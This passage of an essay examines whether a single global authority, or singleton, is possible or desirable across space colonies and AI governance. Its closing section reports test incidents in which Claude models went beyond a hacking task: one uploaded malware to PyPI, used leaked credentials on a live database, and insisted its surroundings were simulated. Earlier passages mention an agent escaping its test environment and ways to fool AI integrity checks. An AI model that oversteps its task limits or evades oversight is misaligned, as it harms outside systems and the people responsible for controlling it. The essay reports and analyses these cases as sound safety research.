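A central authority could try to make its agents strong against outsiders but weak against itself. It might put one AI in charge of a colony's sensors and another in charge of its weapons, and have each report on the other. It might keep control of the only factories that make a vital part. It might also build weapons that stop working unless they regularly receive a new code from Earth.

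These methods get worse with distance. If an agent at Proxima Centauri rebelled, Earth would find out 4.2 years later and stop sending codes, but codes already on their way would keep the weapons working for another 4.2 years. A superintelligent agent might well remove the lock in that time. An enemy who jammed the codes could also disarm the colony without a fight.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) is less worried about distance. He calls delays of minutes or hours "rather trivial" and says delays of years or decades would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer in future. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would cause the trouble that critics of space settlement fear.

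An interstellar authority would be harder to hold together than the comparison with empires suggests. Spanish officials in Manila could wait two years or more for a reply from Madrid, but officials at Proxima Centauri would wait several times as long for one from Earth. Even with shorter delays, Spain lost nearly all of its colonies on the American mainland between 1810 and 1825. Rulers who lived longer might be more patient, but rebellions would still happen just as quickly.

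### Why Deudney and Torres expect conflict

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should not settle space for at least several centuries. According to Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney reasons that geography would make it impossible for scattered colonies to share a government. Colonists would have to adapt their bodies and technology to survive, and their values would change too. These differences would lead to conflict, and nobody could stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI.

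Deudney thinks Earth would be in particular danger because of its strong gravity. An object falling to Earth from far away arrives at 11 km a second or more, with about 15 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. Earth's defenders would need about five times as much energy to send a kilogram out of Earth's gravity as it takes to send one from Mars, and 22 times as much as from the Moon.

Deudney also expects threats from space to push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. That government would not be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition excludes a world government with independent colonies within reach. If Deudney is right, settling space might bring Earth under one government but make it harder for any single authority to govern all of humanity.

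Deudney worries most about colonists who steer asteroids at Earth. The Space Review replies that hitting a planet is much harder than missing it. Earth moves its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid aimed at its centre would miss if it arrived roughly four minutes early or late. An attacker might also have to wait centuries for a large asteroid to come close enough to a particular target. This is a good objection to asteroids as weapons, but it does little to rule out war, because colonies could also have nuclear weapons, which the article says would work better.

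In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford agrees that ungoverned expansion would be dangerous, but points out that countries on Earth already have no government above them. He proposes a federation that would deal only with problems its members could not solve alone. It could grow out of a stronger United Nations or a new World Space Agency. Seeing the Earth from space might give people the sense of common identity that a world government needs.

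Deudney and Crawford are closer than they seem. Crawford quotes a 2018 article in which Deudney argued that the dangers of nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly require a substantial world government. They disagree about whether people could extend one into space. Crawford thinks that if people can solve the political problem on Earth, they can solve it elsewhere. This does not follow, because signals take much longer to travel between planets than across Earth, and a person born on Mars would see Earth as a bright dot in the sky. Even if a federation did extend into space, it would not be a singleton if its members could leave at will.

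The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, applied a similar argument to settling the stars in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlers would evolve and redesign themselves into different species, which might not know whether the others were even conscious. Each would arm itself for safety, and its neighbours would see this as preparation for an attack. The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape this kind of trap by creating a state with a monopoly on force, which he called Leviathan.

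Torres thinks distance would make an interstellar Leviathan useless, like police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light-years away. If war broke out there, Earth would learn of it after 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 years to arrive. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because there might be billions of species and the victim of an attack might not know which one to punish.

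In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher replies that distance also removes reasons to fight. Colonies that rarely communicate and do not compete for resources have little to gain from attacking one another. Ćirković adds that defenders would have far better intelligence and supplies than a fleet that had crossed interstellar space. The defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal, and billions of nearby stars would be undefended.

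He also thinks interstellar travel will always take a great deal of energy. Even a perfectly efficient engine would need about as much energy as humanity now uses in 41 hours to bring one tonne to a quarter of the speed of light. But a civilisation that collected one-thousandth of the Sun's output could gather enough for a 10,000-tonne fleet in a tenth of a second. The energy needed might discourage early colonists from going to war, but it would not discourage a civilisation with that much available.

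These replies address attacks motivated by greed better than those motivated by fear. A colony might attack a peaceful neighbour because it worried about what the neighbour would do later. The danger would depend partly on the speed of weapons. Astronomers on Earth who saw a weapon launched from Gliese 581 would have 61 years to prepare if it travelled at a quarter of the speed of light, but only 75 days at 99 per cent.

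It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone expected attackers to have it in the long run, but Stone leaned towards defenders in the sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026).

Force alone would be an unreliable way for a singleton to hold distant settlements together. If defenders have the advantage, the centre could not recapture a colony that had left. If attackers have the advantage, the centre could punish a rebellious colony, but the colony could also destroy the centre.

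### Sending copies instead of governors

Fenwick notes that *Dark Skies* says little about advanced AI. Such AI might weaken Deudney's argument, because a government could send copies of the same system to every colony rather than rely on officials whose loyalties might change.

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known case that this kind of stability is possible. Lock-in is a state of affairs in which power or values become very hard to change for a very long time. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps even trillions, of years. Applied to a distant colony, the method would work roughly as follows:

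1. Engineers store many digital copies of an AI that has the chosen goals.
2. Computers regularly compare the copies and repair any that have changed.
3. When something unexpected happens, the colony starts a fresh copy of the original AI and asks what to do. This gives much more guidance than a written constitution, which cannot answer questions.
4. Fresh copies also check the AIs that do the daily work, and replace any whose goals have drifted.

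Random copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose that each stored bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, which is far higher than the rate in ordinary computer storage. Once a year, the computers compare all the copies and set each bit to the value found in most of them. The table shows how many errors would survive in a file of a trillion bits.

| Number of copies | Errors that survive |
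|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion a year |
| 3 | 300 million a year |
| 11 | 440 a year |
| 21 | One every 31,000 years |
| 31 | One every 380 billion years |

The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. Comparing the copies would not detect a design fault that damaged every copy in the same way.

Differences in experience are harder to deal with. An AI that governed a colony for centuries would have to learn, and learning might change how it understood its goals. Suppose two copies of an AI govern separate colonies, and each is meant to protect human beings. The people in one colony replace most of their bodies with machinery, and those in the other rewrite their genes. One AI might decide that its people are still human and the other that its people are not, even though neither has a copying error.

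A fresh copy of the original AI could advise each colony, but it would have to rely on local information. A colony at Proxima Centauri could ask Earth for a ruling, but it would wait 8.5 years for the answer. Resetting the colony's AI often would limit its drift from the original but erase much of what it had learned.

Error correction gives little protection against sabotage. Someone who controlled a colony's computers could alter most copies of the AI at once, or tamper with the machines that compared them. Earth might send test questions to check that the AI was unchanged, but the saboteur could keep one original copy to answer them. Separate AIs in the colony could inspect it, unless the saboteur had altered them too.

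A mistake in the original goals would be the most serious problem, because every copy of the system would preserve it. The authority could then last without being the one its founders wanted. Engineers could include a way for Earth to send corrections, but an enemy could try to use it too, and an AI designed to protect its goals might treat a genuine correction as an attack.

### One agency or many?

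Suppose a million copies of one AI each govern a different star system. None gives orders to the others, but all have the same goals. Those shared goals could make them one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, so a singleton might not need a capital or regular communication.

Having the same goals would not keep copies of the AI united if those goals were selfish. If each copy wanted itself to survive and grow, the copies would become rivals, just as two people with identical personalities can fight over the last place in a lifeboat. One copy could give resources to another that needed them more if they all wanted the same laws to apply everywhere.

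The copies would also have to deal with any that went wrong. A faulty or captured copy might control all the energy of a star, and its neighbours would not find out for years. If such failures were rare enough, or if the other copies could always contain them, the group could reasonably count as a singleton, even though no single machine was in charge. Otherwise, it would be a group of similar powers that happened to agree for the time being.

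Using identical copies of one AI would create another danger. Stone considers sending the same AI to every star system, with one central location to keep the copies aligned and tell them about new threats. But a trick or computer virus that worked on one copy might work on all of them, and an enemy who captured the centre could send every system a false update. Stone suspects that the safest arrangement would have enough independent colonies to survive a disaster, but few enough to monitor or coordinate. Independent colonies would prevent a singleton, so the arrangement least likely to end in extinction might not be a singleton.

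### Threats that no singleton could prevent

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its existence. Technically Exists' 2018 blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* gives reasons to doubt that anything could do this. The universe may eventually run out of usable energy, collapse, or expand so violently that it tears everything apart. No agency could survive any of these.

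If the definition of a singleton covers events that no agency could prevent, such as the end of the universe, a singleton is probably impossible. The definition is more useful if it covers only threats that some agency could prevent. The end of the universe would destroy a singleton without putting a rival in its place.

Disasters that somebody could cause are a more serious difficulty. The most extreme example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a sufficiently violent event might start a bubble of more stable space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody would see it coming, because the bubble would arrive at the same time as its light. Physicists do not know whether this can happen. A singleton could protect itself only by making sure that nobody anywhere ever caused it.

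Stone argues that the risk would build up as people settled more stars. Let p be the chance that one star system causes such a disaster in a century, N the number of settled systems and t the number of centuries. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If p is one in a trillion and N is 100 billion, the probability is about 10 per cent after one century, 63 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after fifty. Stone concludes that a disaster would eventually be almost certain if such disasters are possible. Stone puts the probability that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

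The conclusion depends on p staying the same. If p halved every century as people learned to prevent these disasters, the total probability would never rise above about 18 per cent. The chances would also not be independent if copies of one AI governed every system, because the copies would probably all be careful if the AI was reliably careful, and might all share any dangerous flaw it had.

A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that disasters on this scale are possible only if current physics is deeply wrong. Vacuum decay may be an exception, since calculations from current physics suggest that space could be unstable in this way. Another comment suggests that some settlers could survive by flying apart at close to the speed of light. A bubble expanding at light speed would still catch them eventually, unless the expansion of the universe carried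 them out of its reach, which would also put them beyond the reach of any central authority.

Stone thinks a government able to prevent every such disaster would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every way to cause a disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene, requirements that "basically describe God". It would need to find emerging alien civilisations and either cooperate with them or join their governments.

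Because of this, Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it. One early launch would not necessarily make governing it impossible. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri. One travelling at 25 per cent would take 17 years, so it could leave four centuries later and still arrive first. But if the first ship travelled at close to the speed of light, no later ship could go much faster, and a government that had let the first one go might never regain control.

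## Which problems would a singleton solve, and is one needed?

A singleton could end arms races, decide who gets the resources of space, and stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Independent states have managed some such dangers by treaty, although detecting violations has sometimes been easier than stopping them. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest where a single failure would be fatal. Governments and AI companies have started to discuss limits on AI, but no government can yet verify or enforce a limit on a foreign rival.

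The argument for a singleton rests on four premises:

1. Some global problems threaten nearly everything that people value.
2. Independent powers cannot reliably solve these problems.
3. A singleton could.
4. The singleton would be less dangerous than the problems it solved.

The last two are in tension, because an agency strong enough to solve every global problem could also do the most harm if it turned out badly. Bostrom claims only that the argument favours a singleton "of a good type".

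### Bostrom's four problems

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, extreme inequality, harmful evolutionary pressures and a wasteful race to colonise space.

A singleton would have no rival to compete with in an arms race. Arms races are expensive even when they don't lead to war. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, largely to protect themselves from one another. Bostrom worries most about races to build weapons that could cause extinction, including future weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

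Extreme inequality could arise if one state, group or person gained a decisive lead in technology and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom accepts that the winner might then form a singleton, so a singleton could result from this problem as well as solve it. The timing matters to him, because if people created a singleton together before anyone knew who would win, they could agree on how to share the benefits. This is a good reason to prefer a singleton created jointly over other kinds, but it doesn't support one that a state or an AI creates by winning the race.

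Harmful evolutionary pressures arise when the traits that spread fastest are not the ones that make life worth living. Suppose people live as software. Some copy themselves whenever they can, and their numbers grow by 3 per cent a year. Others spend part of their income on friendship and music, and their numbers grow by 2 per cent. If the two groups start out equal, the first will outnumber the second by about 17,000 to one after a thousand years. If one country alone taxed copying, its population would shrink relative to everyone else's. An authority over all the competitors could change which traits spread. The danger is remote for biological people, whose generations take decades. It would not exist if the fastest-growing groups also happened to live well, but Bostrom sees no firm reason to count on that.

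### Colonists who cannot afford to wait

Bostrom's account of the race to colonise space relies on a model from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which a wave of settlement spreads from star to star. A small ship, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at a star and uses the resources there to grow a colony, which later launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights ahead of the wave, so each star belongs to whoever lands first.

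The colonists may start out with many different values, but those who spread slowly find the stars ahead of them already taken. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier is descended from colonists who moved as fast as they could.

The speed of the wave is x/T, where x is the distance between one colony and the next, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including both building and flying. Colonists at the front make x/T as large as possible, subject to the condition:

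N/A ≥ 1

If a colony could expect more than one of its seeds to arrive, it could get ahead by launching fewer seeds sooner. Competition therefore reduces the number launched until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives, and nearly everything the colony builds is lost on the way.

Suppose the next star is 10 light-years away, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and about one in a thousand arrives. A colony starts with enough resources to build one seed, and its resources double every ten years.

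| What the colony does | Years building | Years flying | Distance its descendants cover in 12,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches as soon as it can expect one seed to arrive | 100 | 20 | 1,000 light-years |
| Keeps half of its resources for its own people | 110 | 20 | 923 light-years |
| Keeps 99.9 per cent for its own people | 200 | 20 | 545 light-years |

Colonists who keep half of their resources fall behind, and selection removes them from the front. But the table also suggests that restraint slows colonists less than one might expect. A colony that keeps almost all of its resources still spreads at more than half the top speed, because a growing economy can replace what it has used. Colonists who cared about good lives could also race first and enjoy the stars behind the front later.

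Hanson's results are less bleak than the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" implies. He finds that the wave could leave large regions full of unused resources, including untouched stars like the Sun. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that his settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Ships that traveled much farther in one flight would need few generations, so their builders' original values might survive.

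A singleton would have to act early to prevent such a race. Hanson notes that property rights seem especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) he writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Rival powers might instead divide the stars by treaty before anyone left. In 1494, Spain and Portugal similarly divided the lands beyond Europe along a line through the Atlantic. The treaty helped them avoid war with each other, but England, France and the Netherlands ignored the line.

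### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later made a broader argument for stronger global government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

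Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban physics research, but somebody would rediscover the secret or leak it. They might try to confiscate all the glass, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew it before doing the research.

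Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

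The policing would have to be nearly perfect. If one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 80 of them in a world of eight billion. If the police had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 45 per cent chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would rise to 92 per cent. That level of success would probably require constant surveillance of everyone, which might drive more people to violence.

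Policing does not strictly require a singleton, because nearly 200 states could each watch their own citizens. But if one government refused or was too weak, everyone would be exposed, so Bostrom thinks a general solution needs much stronger global governance as well as policing. For particular dangers he suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

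Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance. The history of nuclear weapons supports him so far, since no terrorist group is known to have built one in eighty years. AI could weaken this evidence by giving many more people an expert's knowledge, though they would still need fissile material. The hypothesis is a strong reason to prepare to impose tighter controls quickly, but a much weaker reason to build a permanent world authority now, before anyone knows whether a technology that dangerous exists or what it would be.

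### An AI police force

In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed a singleton designed to deal with one black ball, superintelligence itself. He assumed that nobody could make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody had to stop everyone from building one. An earlier proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would have given this job to an "AI nanny", but Goertzel's nanny was itself superintelligent and therefore posed the same danger. Turchin wanted to use narrow AI, which performs limited tasks, in two stages:

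1. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the American or the Chinese one, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage. It might find all of a rival's nuclear weapons, break its codes, or plan a nuclear war that it could win. The rival might then accept inspections without a fight, perhaps after a demonstration.
2. The superpower uses the advantage to set up worldwide surveillance. An AI police force looks for people who are building forbidden AI, or planning other catastrophes, and human or robotic forces stop them.

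Turchin called the plan dangerous but realistic. Its first stage is the least realistic, because the superpower would have to overcome every other nuclear arsenal, which nobody can do today. He expected any such advantage to last a year at most, so the superpower would have to act quickly, and its rivals might start a war if they noticed. The plan would therefore begin with the kind of arms race that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

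The police might also need more than narrow AI, because telling forbidden research from permitted research requires understanding AI research, which is among the hardest things general models do. If officials kept control of the police, the singleton would be their government rather than the AI. Turchin's tools would be more useful to states with a treaty, whose inspectors could use narrow AI to search satellite images and chip sales records for signs of cheating.

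### Would anything less do?

The table compares four alternatives that would leave independent powers in place, at least at first.

| Arrangement | Who could defect | How others might notice | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | A member that cheats in secret or leaves | Inspectors, satellites, informers | Sanctions, or a new arms race |
| Joint AI project | A member that runs a second project, or insiders who seize the first | Records of chips and staff, checks by other members | The project breaks up, and the defector keeps what it learned |
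| Agreed pause | A state or company that keeps working | Electricity use, chip records, evaluators inside companies | The others resume work or sabotage the defector |
| AI that only prevents attacks in space | The state that maintains it, or one that attacks from the ground | Shared tracking data | The AI disables the attacker, if it can reach it |

Nuclear treaties have the longest record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each country watching the other. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 to roughly 12,000.

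Arms control has also failed. In 1992 inspectors found evidence that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By then other governments had known about the violation for 14 years, but none was willing to go to war over it. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' largest nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

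A treaty without inspections can fail much worse. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Arms control in space has worked best for acts that everyone can see. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon there since the 1963 treaty that banned such tests. Bans on equipment have been harder to agree on and to check, because a satellite that can tow away a broken spacecraft can also tow away a working one. The United States rejected a ban on space weapons that Russia and China first proposed in 2008, partly because it had no way to verify compliance. Even the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is under strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing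 a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied this, but vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

Treaties can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but they rarely stop every determined state. For nuclear weapons, slowing the spread has been enough to prevent another nuclear war so far, even though India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs. The world might not survive one defection from a ban on AI if the defector's AI could overpower everyone else or escape the defector's control. Whether treaties are enough depends on how many failures the world can tolerate, which may be none for some technologies.

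### A joint project, a pause or a guard in orbit

States could remove the reason to race by building advanced AI together. Each member would have engineers inside the project, and no member could use the system without the others' consent. But the members would have to agree on its goals. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on the most powerful systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. A member could also copy the joint project's discoveries into a secret project of its own. If the members prevented this by enforcing a ban on all other advanced AI, joint development may be more likely to create a singleton than to avoid one, because the project would have no competitors and whoever controlled it could become a singleton.

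A pause would leave the existing powers in place but might be hard to sustain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in continuing, though he also wants the law to slow his company down. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

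Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go much further. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough.

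Lifland estimates that the milder measures might achieve little. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day trial period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Holding up one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, but the pattern makes sense because researchers who cannot train a large model can still look for better methods.

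The main difficulty in checking a pause is that research on new ideas is hard to detect. Foreign governments can look for the thousands of chips and the great deal of electricity that a large training run needs, but a few researchers with a better idea need neither. A state that kept working on ideas during the pause could move ahead very quickly when it ended.

A narrower option would be an AI that only prevented attacks in space. It might control a few hundred satellites, watch for spacecraft that approached others without permission, and push away or disable any that attacked. In 1978 France proposed a milder version, an international agency with its own satellites to monitor arms agreements and crises, but neither superpower supported it.

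Such an AI could make space safer without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent, as long as it could not stop missiles. That restriction would be hard to keep, since interceptors able to destroy an armed satellite might also be able to destroy a missile or a rocket. The state that maintained the AI could exempt its own satellites with a software update, so other members would need to inspect every update and share control of the ground stations. The AI also could not counter jammers on the ground, prevent a pandemic, or stop a company from training a superintelligence. It would solve a small part of one of Bostrom's four problems and none of the others. But it would not be a singleton, and its failure would do much less harm than a singleton's.

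### What governments and companies have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements and says the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a crisis-prevention memorandum as soon as possible. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Within a week, however, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

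A hotline between the United States and China might keep them from going to war by mistake, for example if an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers. It would not stop either country from building a superintelligence. The two governments could also use talks to agree on what counts as dangerous, which they would have to do before agreeing on inspections.

In the United States, six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

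OpenAI has made a more ambitious proposal, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, set it out in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Laboratories would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In September one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of its test environment. The company says it responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

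OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared limits and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that perplexity is not enough because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback.

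*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's concerns about limiting AI models based on how well they predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on prediction would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its prediction score look worse, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned AI. In addition to prediction, he wants to track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

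The last of these matters most for preventing a singleton, because rapid self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. It is also the hardest to check from outside. Anthropic explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, and that it has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it uses its computing power. Even evaluators with good access may struggle. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Chinese and American inspectors would get far less access to laboratories in each other's countries.

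Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would start with such evaluators, then coordinate companies in democratic countries, and then approach authoritarian governments, though he does not insist on this order. This is easier than starting with a global treaty. But limits that covered only democratic countries would not stop China from forming a singleton, and might help it catch up.

### When an agreement would itself be a singleton

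OpenAI does not want its limits to lead to a singleton. *Introducing AI Futures*, another of its publications, calls for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. A very successful agreement might produce a singleton anyway, because Bostrom's definition of an "agency" covers a stable alliance or a universally enforced code.

Most treaties fall far short of being a singleton. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, so the treaty cannot protect its own supremacy. Suppose instead that the United States and China jointly inspected every large data centre and destroyed any that broke their rules. They could then stop a third country from building a dangerous AI, but either of them could still withdraw, and there would be two top powers. If they handed enforcement to a system that neither could leave or defeat, there would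 be only one top power. An agreement that could only limit AI would still not qualify, because it would lack the wider control that Bostrom's definition requires.

The claim that only a singleton can solve humanity's coordination problems is partly true by definition, because if independent powers could reliably solve all of these problems, including by force against anyone who refused, Bostrom would say they had formed a singleton. The practical question is whether weaker agreements would be enough, each covering one danger and able to fail without undermining the others.

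It may also be hard to tell when an agreement has become a singleton. The American states formed a union in the 1780s without settling whether a member could leave. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and a civil war established that they could not.

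## What would make a singleton dangerous?

A singleton would be dangerous because nobody outside it could stop it, offer refuge from it or show its people that a better life was possible. An AI might form one while pursuing the wrong goals, or a few people might use an obedient AI to rule everyone else. A well-meaning government might also give an AI a mistaken order that nobody could withdraw. Independent powers can make equally bad mistakes, but the world is more likely to recover from them, unless those mistakes kill everyone.

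### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom raises the main objection to a singleton in the essay that defines it. He writes that states can go bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a world of many states, several things limit the damage one bad state can do.

A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, as the Soviet Union did. Its people may leave, as about three million East Germans did before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Ideas and inventions arrive from abroad, and a prosperous neighbour gives reformers an example to cite. Other states may also invade. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, after the regime had killed roughly a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years.

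These corrections are slow and unreliable. Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly because the Khmer Rouge kept attacking its border, and one family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A singleton would therefore remove a protection that often fails, but today those failures leave most of the world unharmed.

Bostrom also says that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that an attempt to create one by force could start a war with the powers that opposed it. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could have drawbacks and risks too.

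He answers the main objection by arguing that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. China did something similar in 1980, when it let Shenzhen experiment with markets and later copied what worked. Internal diversity is a good defence against bad policies, but it offers little protection from a bad ruler, who can end it. Hong Kong was supposed to keep its own system until 2047, but in 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that crushed most of the opposition there.

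### An AI that goes beyond its task

Zweibelson's hostile singleton, which enslaves or exterminates humanity, is the extreme case of a misaligned AI. No AI has done anything comparable, but some have broken into real computer systems during tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving four Claude models and seven test runs. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

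Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It spent hours trying to register an email address and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

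In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures. Further experiments changed the company's view:

- Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. Those copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the test itself, the model had clearly said so after only 1 per cent of its actions.
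- Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but did not make it less likely to continue. An unambiguous statement did stop it from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three steps earlier.

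In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Training can evidently reduce this behaviour, though Anthropic warns that models may act differently in a simulation. The company found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The models were asked to hack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

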